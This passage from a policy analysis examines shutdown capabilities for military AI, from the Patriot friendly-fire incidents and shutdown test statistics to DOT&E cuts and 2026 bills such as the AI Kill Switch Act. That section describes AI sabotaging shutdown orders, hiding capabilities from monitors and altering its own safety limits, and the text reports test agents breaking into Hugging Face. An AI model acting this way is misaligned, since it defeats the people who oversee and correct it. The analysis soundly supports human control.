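A minute is a short time for a crew that has been idle all night. Hawley quotes an Army general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People also need a minimum amount of time to make a decision, however good their equipment is. ARI cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and keep improving it for up to about seven. ARI therefore wants a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defense. Part of this research tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so the exact numbers may not apply to a missile crew, who have to interpret a radar screen and could die if they wait too long.

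After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, which was close to a partial shutdown. The computer could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was supposed to give people a second look before each shot.

Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode with a target on the screen, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

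An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight. His argument is persuasive. The option to abort couldn't compensate for the officer's misunderstanding of the control, because he didn't realize he had ordered a launch and would have had to notice it, understand it and cancel it within seconds.

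Standby had blocked Patriot's last step while the earlier steps kept running, so the pending action went ahead as soon as someone removed the block. AI agents could fail in the same way. If staff block an agent's access for an hour but leave its queue intact, the delayed jobs may run as soon as they restore access. A safe restart would clear the queue and show the operator what mode the system is in before reconnecting anything that can cause harm.

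Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reported that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion and hit friendly aircraft in two of them. An Army briefing recommended operating the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also wanted operators to have more control. It noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the system had faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

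More human control would probably have helped in 2003, when nearly everything in the sky was friendly. It would help much less against dozens of missiles at once, and Hawley, despite his criticism, accepted that some attacks call for near-autonomous defense. A single rule for how much time people must have would not suit both situations.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission first. In Hawley's view, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", and the troops Patriot was protecting were lucky there were no more missiles to shoot down.

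## Working without the AI and testing the shutdown

Holding the Patriot system back in 2003 was tolerable because few enemy missiles were left to stop. In a heavier attack, switching off an automated defense could kill more people than leaving a faulty one running. Supporters of a shutdown capability for weapons have to answer that objection, and their answer depends on what takes over when the AI stops.

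### The cost of stopping in a fight

Suppose 20 missiles arrive within two minutes and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. An automatic system that fires at all 20 would let about 4 through. If the system is off and the crew needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the crew can fire at only 8, and about 14 missiles get through. In this example, shutting the system off lets about ten more missiles through, so a commander would want strong evidence of a fault before doing it. The case for shutting it off is stronger when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, as in 2003.

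Jamming can make a shutdown even more damaging. ARI accepts that a drone that needs its operator stops working when an enemy cuts the link, while an autonomous one can continue its mission.

Luna raised another version of the objection when she said, according to RT en Español, that only AI can fight AI. If hostile agents attempted 500 actions a second on a military network, no staff could check them all by hand. But the staff could disconnect the network, which would stop both the outside attack and the network's own work. A fallback doesn't have to do the AI's job at the AI's speed if a cruder measure limits the damage. And if Luna meant American AI that had gone out of control, as Zvezda's version suggests, shutting it down would be one way to fight it.

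The objection is weaker for AI that picks targets for American strikes. The Pentagon's figure is 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so a day without Maven might postpone a few hundred strikes. That could be serious for troops in a ground battle, but many fixed targets would still be there the next day. Leaving a faulty targeting tool on can also send weapons at the wrong people. ARI notes documented targeting errors in the operations against Iran, though it doesn't establish that AI caused them.

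### A simpler fallback

In many cases a commander can stop the faulty part and keep the rest running. An air defense crew that distrusts the AI's labels could stop it from classifying targets but keep the radar tracks and the automatic steering of interceptors. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, who thinks people could approve targets without much delay in many applications. Homing missiles and torpedoes already steer themselves after launch, so people would have to choose the target but not guide the weapon.

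Where even that takes too long, the fallback can be simpler software. A future defense built on machine learning could keep fixed rules like Patriot's in reserve, such as firing at any object that approaches above a certain speed and gives no friendly identification. The rules would be as fast as the AI but worse at handling unusual targets, and a slow attack drone might not trigger them. They could also lead to the same mistake that killed the Tornado's crew, so the fallback needs testing as much as the AI does.

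People can usually take over office work and planning, but they may get much less done. In the Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had once needed more than 2,000. If that ratio held in a war, the same 20 people without the software would manage about 1 percent of the work. The Pentagon won't keep another 1,980 people on standby, so a realistic plan has to list what the staff will stop doing. They might handle only targets that threaten friendly troops in the next few hours and leave everything else until the system returns.

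### Keeping the manual skill

People also have to remember how to do the work. The crash of Air France Flight 447 is an example from civil aviation of the loss of practice that worried Hawley. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the pilots had put the plane into a stall. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

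The US Naval Academy acted on a similar worry without waiting for an accident. It had dropped celestial navigation, which uses the stars to find a ship's position, after satellite navigation arrived, but began teaching it again in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks. A sextant is far less precise than a satellite receiver but doesn't depend on the same signals, and a good fallback needs that independence.

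Regular practice need not reduce output much. A targeting team that worked one shift in 20 without its AI would lose at most 5 percent of its output, even if it got nothing done by hand. Missile crews can practice by replaying recorded attacks in a simulator with the automatic mode off. ARI argues that operators also need displays that show the basis for the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

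### What should trigger a shutdown

A system could be designed to stop when its confidence falls too low. This is unreliable for machine learning, because a model in unfamiliar conditions can give wrong answers with high confidence. According to ARI, Maven's developers first trained its vision models on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Americans tried the software in Ukraine after Russia invaded, it was of little use until the developers added satellite images of the country. A rule requiring new tests before use in a new region would have caught this problem, which the model's confidence scores would not have reliably revealed.

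Better triggers rely on something outside the model. The table gives some possibilities, inferred from the failures and rules already described.

| Trigger | Who or what should act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A drone leaves its area, or an agent exceeds a set number of actions | An automatic limit | False position data can hide the breach |
| Two separate sensors disagree about a target | An automatic hold on firing, then the operator | An enemy can cause the disagreement |
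| Someone has altered the model or its logs | The officer on duty, for every copy | The signs may appear late |
| A unit moves the AI to a new region or task | The commander, before anyone uses it | Nobody knows exactly how different is too different |
| A ceasefire begins | The commander | The order may not get through |

An automatic trigger suits a stop that does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as pausing an agent that has sent 1,000 messages in a minute. But wrongly stopping a ship's last defensive gun during an attack could let the attackers sink the ship, so the automatic monitor should probably warn the crew and leave the decision to them.

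### False shutdowns

Even a good monitor sometimes stops a healthy system. Take 500 systems that run all year, each of which trips wrongly once in 10,000 hours on average:

500 systems × 8,760 hours ÷ 10,000 hours = 438 false shutdowns a year

Each system would shut down by mistake only about once every 14 months, which its owner may find acceptable, but across the force false shutdowns would happen more than once a day. If there were also five real faults a year and the monitors caught them all, 99 percent of shutdowns would be false. Crews who experience this may start to ignore the warnings or bypass the monitor, and then it will not help with real faults either.

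The average also doesn't show when the false shutdowns happen. Jamming, smoke and unfamiliar targets are more likely to make a monitor trigger one than a quiet night at a base is, so many of the 438 could happen close together during a battle.

One remedy is to fit three monitors and stop the system only when at least two of them trip within the same hour. If each still trips wrongly once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, the whole force would have a false shutdown about once in seven or eight years. This arrangement would also catch more real faults, about 97 percent if each monitor alone catches 90 percent. These are best-case figures, because a jammer that disrupts one monitor may well disrupt all three.

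After each shutdown, someone has to decide whether it was justified. The commander needs a quick answer before restarting the system, but people outside the unit should do the fuller review, since the unit has a stake in the outcome. They would check whether the trigger was sound, how long each part of the shutdown took and whether the fallback worked. If each false shutdown took two working days to review, 438 of them would occupy about four people for a year. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee wants a central repository of failures and near misses, which would help reviewers spot recurring faults.

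The reviewers should also be slow to punish. An operator who expects a reprimand for stopping a system that was working properly will hesitate when another appears to malfunction. Operators may also face punishment for not stopping a system, as with the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting a missile within seconds. A sensible rule would protect anyone who made an honest decision on the information available at the time, and the reviewers should use false shutdowns to improve the monitor.

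### How many successful tests are enough

A single successful shutdown may have been luck. Testers have to define success before they can call the capability proven. For example, they could require the system to reach a safe state within 30 seconds of the order, with the fallback working. Any other result would count as a failure, including a stop that takes 31 seconds.

If the shutdown works 95 percent of the time, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95 to the 59th power, or a little under 5 percent. A less reliable system would have an even smaller chance. So if testers plan 59 trials and see no failures, they can claim at least 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent confidence means that a system below the reliability standard would pass the test less than one time in 20.

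Higher standards soon become expensive:

| Reliability to support, at 95% confidence | Trials, with no failures | Duration at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 2 months |
| 99% | 299 | 10 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 8 years |

Testers can allow one failure if they plan for it, but the 95 percent standard then takes 93 trials instead of 59. If they repair the system after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier successes belong to a different version. The same applies when a supplier replaces a model and the change could affect how it stops. If a supplier did this every month, there would be no time to complete 59 daily trials.

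Some trials also destroy the equipment. Testing self-destruction on 299 attack drones at $5,000 each would cost about $1.5 million in drones. A program on this scale could afford that, but it couldn't afford to destroy large aircraft in the same way, so engineers would test most of a large aircraft's flight termination system on the ground. They would then need other evidence that the equipment works the same way in the air.

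The choice of drones also matters. Testing one drone 299 times gives a good estimate for that drone, but testing 299 drones once each, picked at random from those in service, can also reveal a bad batch or a careless repair. Repeated trials of a well-maintained JLENS deflation device would not have revealed that the one on the runaway airship had no batteries.

If testers time each shutdown instead of recording only a pass or fail, then after 59 trials they can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of shutdowns will take no longer than the slowest one they saw. The average would be misleading because the rare slow shutdowns do the most damage.

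### Stopping 200 systems at once

Luna's request, at least in the Russian version, covers all the systems in the current defense. A reliability that sounds high for one machine can be too low for a large group. If 200 independent systems each stop 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent. On average, two would keep running. For a 95 percent chance that all 200 stop, each would have to stop about 99.97 percent of the time, and supporting that figure would take more than 10,000 trials without a failure.

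Adding a second way to stop each system is usually a better use of effort than perfecting the first. If a drone has two independent methods that each work 99 percent of the time, both will fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that all 200 drones stop rises to about 98 percent. Testers could support the 99 percent figure with 299 trials of each method.

The weak point in all these calculations is the assumption that the two methods fail independently. An expired key, a faulty update or a jammer could defeat both on the same drone. If one in ten of the first method's failures has a cause that also disables the second, the chance that a particular drone keeps running rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.11 percent, and the chance that all 200 stop falls from 98 percent to about 81 percent.

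A single fault can also affect the whole group. In the extreme case, all 200 drones rely on one control station that works 99 percent of the time, and nothing else can fail. The chance that all of them stop is then 99 percent, compared with 13 percent for independent drones. But in the remaining 1 percent of cases, none of them stops, whereas 200 independent drones would practically never all fail together. A single percentage for "all stop" doesn't show this difference, so testers should also report the largest number of systems that one fault could leave running.

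More trials under the same conditions won't reveal a shared cause of failure that those conditions never trigger. To find one, testers have to list everything the systems share and make each item fail in turn. They might let a key expire, shut down the main control station or send all the drones the same false position. The two stopping methods should then use different radios, power supplies and software where possible.

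### A realistic drill

Testing the parts separately also leaves out the users. The Claude phase-out did not show how they would handle a sudden shutdown, because they had months to prepare, whereas a realistic drill would give them no warning.

A drill for Maven might take place at a headquarters during an exercise in the United States, where a mistake couldn't lead to a real strike. Evaluators would choose the day and tell only the exercise director and a safety officer. At 3 a.m. they would add false vehicles to the map and start a clock. They would also cut the main network link, as jamming or a cyberattack might, so the staff had to use a backup radio or telephone.

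The staff would first have to notice that the vehicles were false. Someone would then find the right entry in the shutdown register, reach a person with the authority to stop the vision models, and get the order to someone with the access to do it. The evaluators would separately time how long it took to notice the problem, decide to stop the models, send the order and stop them, since a slow decision needs a different remedy from a slow server. They would also try every known route to get new detections from the models, and check whether the false vehicles were still on the map.

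The staff would then work without the vision models for 12 hours. A team can get through ten minutes with almost any fallback, but over 12 hours it has to hand over to another shift and cope with a growing backlog. The evaluators would count the targets the staff found, the ones they got wrong and the urgent requests they missed. The drill would end with a restart, which can release old jobs that nobody wants any more.

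A drone drill is harder to stage because real jamming can disrupt civilian navigation and telephones nearby. The military has to jam signals on suitable ranges or imitate jamming by disconnecting radios, which is safer but doesn't show how well the receiver works through noise. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has described gaps in its ability to test long-range attacks that depend on networks.

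The Pentagon will never be able to run enough full drills to show statistically that a shutdown is highly reliable. Twelve monthly drills without a failure would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that it works at least about 78 percent of the time. Full drills are mainly useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a wrong telephone number in the register. The Pentagon needs hundreds of cheap trials of each stopping method as well as a few full drills. It also needs someone independent to check that the units didn't make the trials or drills too easy.

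### The Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the obvious candidate for that job. It oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter published in August by the office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote the letter to protest cuts to DOT&E.

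Hegseth ordered those cuts in May 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes his view that some of the office's functions were "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory" and that it slowed the delivery of good weapons. Delays do leave troops using worse equipment while they wait. But a year later, according to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis to justify the reorganization.

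GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Warren and Norcross, citing the same audit, put the starting figure at 126, so the first cut removed either two-thirds or three-quarters of the positions. By January, the cyber unit had nine of its ten positions back, but the land warfare unit had five of 19.

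The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, and staff cuts don't explain all of the drop. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) lists canceled and merged programs among the reasons. It also reports that the office lost expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, so the office is less able to judge the drills that a shutdown capability most needs.

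Fast-track purchases are another gap. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of the programs that skip some of the usual buying steps. By February 2026, its list still included only 15 of about 110 such programs. The military can run its own tests on a drone bought this way, but possibly without DOT&E's independent check.

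The Pentagon then asked Congress to cut the test office's budget by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Over the same period, the Pentagon wanted its regular yearly budget for research, development and testing to grow from $144.9 billion to $218.8 billion. The test office's share would fall from about 23 cents in every $100 to 5 cents.

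Congress had already objected to the staff cuts. In their agreement on 2026 spending, House and Senate negotiators gave Pentagon test activities about $18 million more than the White House had requested, as ArcaMax reported, and added a nonbinding statement of concern. The 2026 NDAA also requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to do its duties. Warren and Norcross argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. But the law, as they quote it, sets no minimum amount, so the Pentagon could argue that a smaller office needs less.

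To restore the office, Congress would probably have to protect its posts as well as its budget. The office's 2026 budget was about 4 percent below the previous year's spending, but in January it had roughly half the positions that GAO listed before the cuts. The reorganization also replaced the senior officials who served as deputy directors with lower-ranking staff. The House's version of the 2027 NDAA has a section on the deputy directors, according to the contents list on Bill Sponsor.

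By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports, the public's best source on test results, from its website. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. Without such reports, outsiders would have little chance of learning whether a weapon had failed a shutdown test.

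A House spending bill from June would give the office $127.4 million for 2027, which is $15 million more than the Pentagon requested but 62 percent less than in 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the office to take on testing AI and autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills for 2027, including the one for defense, on 16 November. A week later, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Congress had not yet settled the year's spending.

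## What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress were trying to write shutdown rules into law months before Luna's interview. In June and July 2026, they introduced at least six bills that would give people more control over military AI or the most powerful commercial models, and a Senate committee included much of one bill in its version of the 2027 NDAA. None of the bills fully matches the Russian version of her request, which was for a way to immediately disable all the AI in the country's current defenses.

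### The Coons–Reed bill

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* comes closest to what Luna wanted. Sens. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both Democrats, introduced it on 8 June. It would require the Pentagon to design and deploy AI so that human operators "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended or illegal behavior.

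The sponsors' one-page summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), goes further than the bill by describing operators who can "manually disengage or deactivate any deployed AI-enabled system". The bill's deactivation clause covers only systems that misbehave. It also omits the word "manually", so an officer could probably comply by having another program stop the AI.

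The bill's wording is close to the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, so its main effect would be to turn a policy that the Secretary of Defense can cancel into a law that only Congress can change. The bill also adds the word "illegal", which is useful. A weapon that kept attacking after a ceasefire might be working as designed, but its attacks could be illegal, so operators would need a way to stop it.

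Luna wanted safeguards in the systems the country has now, and the bill is stronger on existing systems than Directive 3000.09. Each review would expire after three years, and the Pentagon would have to repeat it. Weapons that the directive had exempted from review would need one, unless the bill exempts them too. But the bill sets no deadline for these reviews and no limit on how long a shutdown may take.

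It also sorts AI into two levels of risk. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Other AI is Level 2 if its failure would severely affect its mission, or if it uses personal or medical records that privacy law protects. A chatbot that looks up soldiers' medical files could therefore be in the same level as Maven.

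The bill's requirements for the two levels are nearly the same, although Coons' office presents the levels as a way to match human oversight to risk. Both levels require keeping a means of deactivation and conducting reviews before development and fielding. Level 2 adds only a privacy assessment, and only for AI that is not a weapon.

### When the duty would end

According to the sponsors' summary, the manual override would be necessary only until AI systems "achieve a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". The bill sets no such general threshold. It lets the Secretary exempt individual weapons that no human operator monitors continuously, after finding each one "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than reviewed alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees, any one of which can block the exemption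 by objecting within 30 days.

On paper, beating the supervised alternative is a harder test than matching it. If the supervised weapon failed in 1 percent of uses and the unsupervised one in 0.5 percent, testers would need about 4,700 trials of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The bill sets no standard of evidence, so the Secretary could decide after far less testing.

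A low average error rate is also a weak reason to drop the shutdown requirement. A weapon can make fewer mistakes than a supervised one for years and still need to be shut down if a faulty update reaches every copy.

Other weapons would be exempt from the start, including mines and operator-supervised guns that intercept sudden or massed attacks. Directive 3000.09 exempts these guns only from the senior review, while the Coons–Reed bill would also exempt them from its shutdown requirement. The difference may matter little in practice, because a weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its operators can override it. The bill's exemption for cyber tools that the Pentagon reasonably judges non-lethal matters more. It could cover an AI agent running out of control on a network, which is close to what Luna seemed to have in mind when she talked about fighting AI with AI.

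The list of exempt weapons also includes systems "that are not weapon systems". Taken literally, this clause exempts nothing. But if Pentagon lawyers read it as covering all AI outside weapons, the shutdown duty would not apply to Maven or to the agents on GenAI.mil, even though the bill sets risk levels for such software. Congress would have to fix the clause for the duty to cover close to "all" systems.

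The choice of reviewer is another weakness. Directive 3000.09 requires several senior officials to approve a weapon, but the bill would give both reviews to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, currently Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He would have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs only before fielding. One reviewer would be quicker, but Michael would be checking technology that his own office may have helped to develop.

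The testing rules are better. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, would have to make sure each covered system works in realistic conditions "regardless of the acquisition pathway", which would close the gap for fast-track purchases. It would also have to confirm that trained operators have a "clear ability" to deactivate system functions. But the office has roughly half its former staff and could not do this thoroughly for every AI system the Pentagon buys.

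### The Senate's defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the NDAA on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The draft's AI rules largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and borrow substantially from another by Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's Republican majority accepted them, so the idea had some support in both parties before Luna spoke.

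The committee's text would require autonomous weapons and related AI to allow human supervision and include methods for intervention or termination. They would also have to include fail-safes that enable manual control, give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behavior and near misses in an incident repository.

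"Termination" in Kelly's bill means ending the use of force, which doesn't necessarily stop the AI. The Senate's NDAA might also require a way to deactivate the software, depending on how much of the Coons–Reed wording the committee kept.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI but would forbid a few. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) lists them: launching nuclear weapons, tracking or targeting individuals in the United States, and applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

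Other parts of the bill could help with a shutdown. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents and an assessment of how AI affects "warfighter skill retention", which is relevant to whether people could still do the work without AI. Another section would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. That command could give the services a common shutdown procedure, although the section's title doesn't mention one.

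If the Pentagon ignored the shutdown rules, Congress's most practical remedy would probably be to limit its funding. The same contents list has two sections limiting travel funds for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, although neither title connects the limit to AI. Congress could limit funds in the same way to demand proof that shutdown controls work.

### The House bill and the final text

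The House Armed Services Committee approved its own NDAA by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The full House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July.

Public accounts of the House bill do not describe a shutdown requirement like the Senate's. One section of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would create a central repository of test facilities across the country, and another would expand trials of near real-time monitoring in weapon platforms. More test sites could make it easier to run drills with jamming, and better monitoring could help people notice faults sooner, but neither section would give operators a way to stop a system.

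The NDAA for 2026 already required the Pentagon to develop a standard assessment for the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The Pentagon could add a shutdown test to that assessment without a new law.

The Senate's bill then stalled. The majority leader moved to bring it to the floor on 24 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records a vote on limiting debate on 14 July and a new motion to take up the bill on 27 July. BillTrack50 (2026) lists an earlier motion, which was withdrawn on 23 July. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) still compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the NDAA by its Senate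 bill number.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the full Senate has passed the bill or that the two chambers have agreed on a final text. Negotiators could still work from the committee's draft, as they have in other years when the Senate ran out of time, but House negotiators would have to accept shutdown rules that their own chamber doesn't seem to have passed. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires.

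### Kelly's bill and two alternatives

Sen. Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, S. 4682, on 4 June. The committee adopted his measure on human responsibility, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

Kelly's original bill would require mechanisms that let commanders or operators "intervene in or terminate the use of force". It weakens this requirement by applying it only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a missile without a radio link could argue that stopping it in flight was not appropriate given its design. The design would then determine whether the rule applied, even though a safety rule is meant to influence the design.

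The bill also calls for fail-safes that enable manual control of systems that are "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". Jamming can prevent manual control of a remotely operated drone, so these fail-safes would not replace a preset behavior.

Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, dealt with this problem better in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which he introduced on 8 June. Under his bill, an unmanned weapon that lost contact could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. This would work under jamming, but it would also remove some of the autonomy that militaries most want in those conditions. The bill would also require procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions." That goes further than Directive 3000.09, which might require only a control that turns off target selection.

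The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June by Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, covers more than weapons. It applies to "high-consequence" AI, including software that recommends targets for lethal operations and AI for cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's networks. Before deployment, a senior official would have to ensure that operators had procedures to "activate, deactivate, override, or terminate system functions" and knew when to use them. The Pentagon would also need fallback procedures. The bill would clearly cover Maven's targeting work, so it fits some of the most dangerous AI outside weapons better than Coons–Reed does.

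The best parts of Kelly's bill concern practice and testing. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, so they could still work when the AI was unavailable. They could report concerns about a system "without fear of reprisal". DOT&E would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fielded it. The office would also arrange independent attempts to defeat each such weapon, including by jamming, and retest it after significant software updates. Kelly wanted the Pentagon to model the incident repository on aviation's safety reporting systems where practicable.

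### Naming who can stop an attack

Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Tom Barrett (R-Michigan) introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House on 16 July. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system.

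The Beyer bill addresses who gives the order, which the Coons–Reed bill leaves open, but it does not require the equipment to have a working control. An officer could be responsible for stopping an attack and have no means of doing it. That would make it easier to assign blame afterwards but would not make the weapon safer.

The bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a person who merely oversees the weapon might satisfy the requirement. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes a stricter bill, one that ensures humans make the final decision to use lethal force.

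For five years, commanders or operators would also have to check each target against a second source or data that did not come exclusively from AI. This might take less work than it seems. At the Iran war's pace of about 340 targets a day, ten-minute checks would take 57 hours of work a day, or roughly seven people on eight-hour shifts. Some targets would take far longer, particularly if someone first had to send out a drone as the second source.

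Missile defenses and other systems that intercept weapons aimed at the United States or its forces are exempt, because a crew may have a minute or less to act. But the exemption would apply on quiet days as well as during a mass attack, and it would cover Patriot, which killed three allied and American airmen in 2003. The Coons–Reed exemption is better because it covers only operator-supervised weapons that fire on objects during sudden or massed attacks or to defend deployed unmanned vehicles.

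After a year, the Pentagon would have to report to Congress how far the rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Such a report would be valuable whatever its findings, because most claims about whether human oversight slows the military currently lack evidence. Axios considered the NDAA the most likely way for any such limits to become law.

### Reports from large suppliers

After Luna's interview, Gillibrand and Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent reported on in October. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and whether the models have evaded safeguards or taken unprompted actions.

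The bill would give a company 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model. The seven days would start when the company discovered that the problem was material. If its staff spent three weeks deciding whether it was, the Pentagon could learn of the problem four weeks after they first saw it.

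The bill would help mainly with detection. An officer who sees a model behave strangely could find out whether the supplier had already seen the same behavior elsewhere. If so, that might justify stopping every copy. The bill does not require a shutdown capability, and neither deadline would itself stop an AI system.

The $100 million threshold would probably cover the four frontier AI companies whose 2025 contracts had ceilings of up to $200 million each, if the Pentagon counted the ceiling rather than just the money spent. It would miss a small company with a $20 million contract for software that picks targets for drones. Banks told Vincent that the reports would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". That explains why the bill focuses on large suppliers, whose models thieves and spies most want. A section of the Senate's NDAA has almost the same title as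 the bill, so the committee may already have adopted a version of the proposal in June.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would put the shutdown duty on developers. Lieu and Moran announced the bill on 23 July, after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, the draft dates from 13 July, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced before the break-in.

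The bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offered such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down.

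The Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to use these powers after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- AI or anyone else sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the AI does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
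- the developer or operator loses control, for example because the AI changes its own safety restrictions without permission.

Homeland Security would have to respond proportionately, so it could order a slowdown where a full shutdown would be excessive. Incidents during structured testing would not count, but it is unclear whether that exception would still apply if the AI broke out of the test.

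A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. After 25 days at that rate, the smallest company the bill covers would owe as much as its AI earns in revenue in a year. The bill requires companies to save the model's weights, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", but sets no deadline for the shutdown.

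The bill does not mention military use. The Pentagon doesn't sell AI, so it would not have to comply as a developer, and the duty would not cover models and weapons it builds for itself. But many of its suppliers could be covered, and the bill has no exemption for what they sell to the armed forces.

That conflicts with the Pentagon's position on suppliers. Read literally, the bill could require Anthropic to be able to stop Claude Gov, the version that the company told the courts it cannot stop. The bill would then mandate the power that Michael feared Anthropic had. Homeland Security might avoid this conflict when it writes the rules, since it must consider how developers make their models' weights available.

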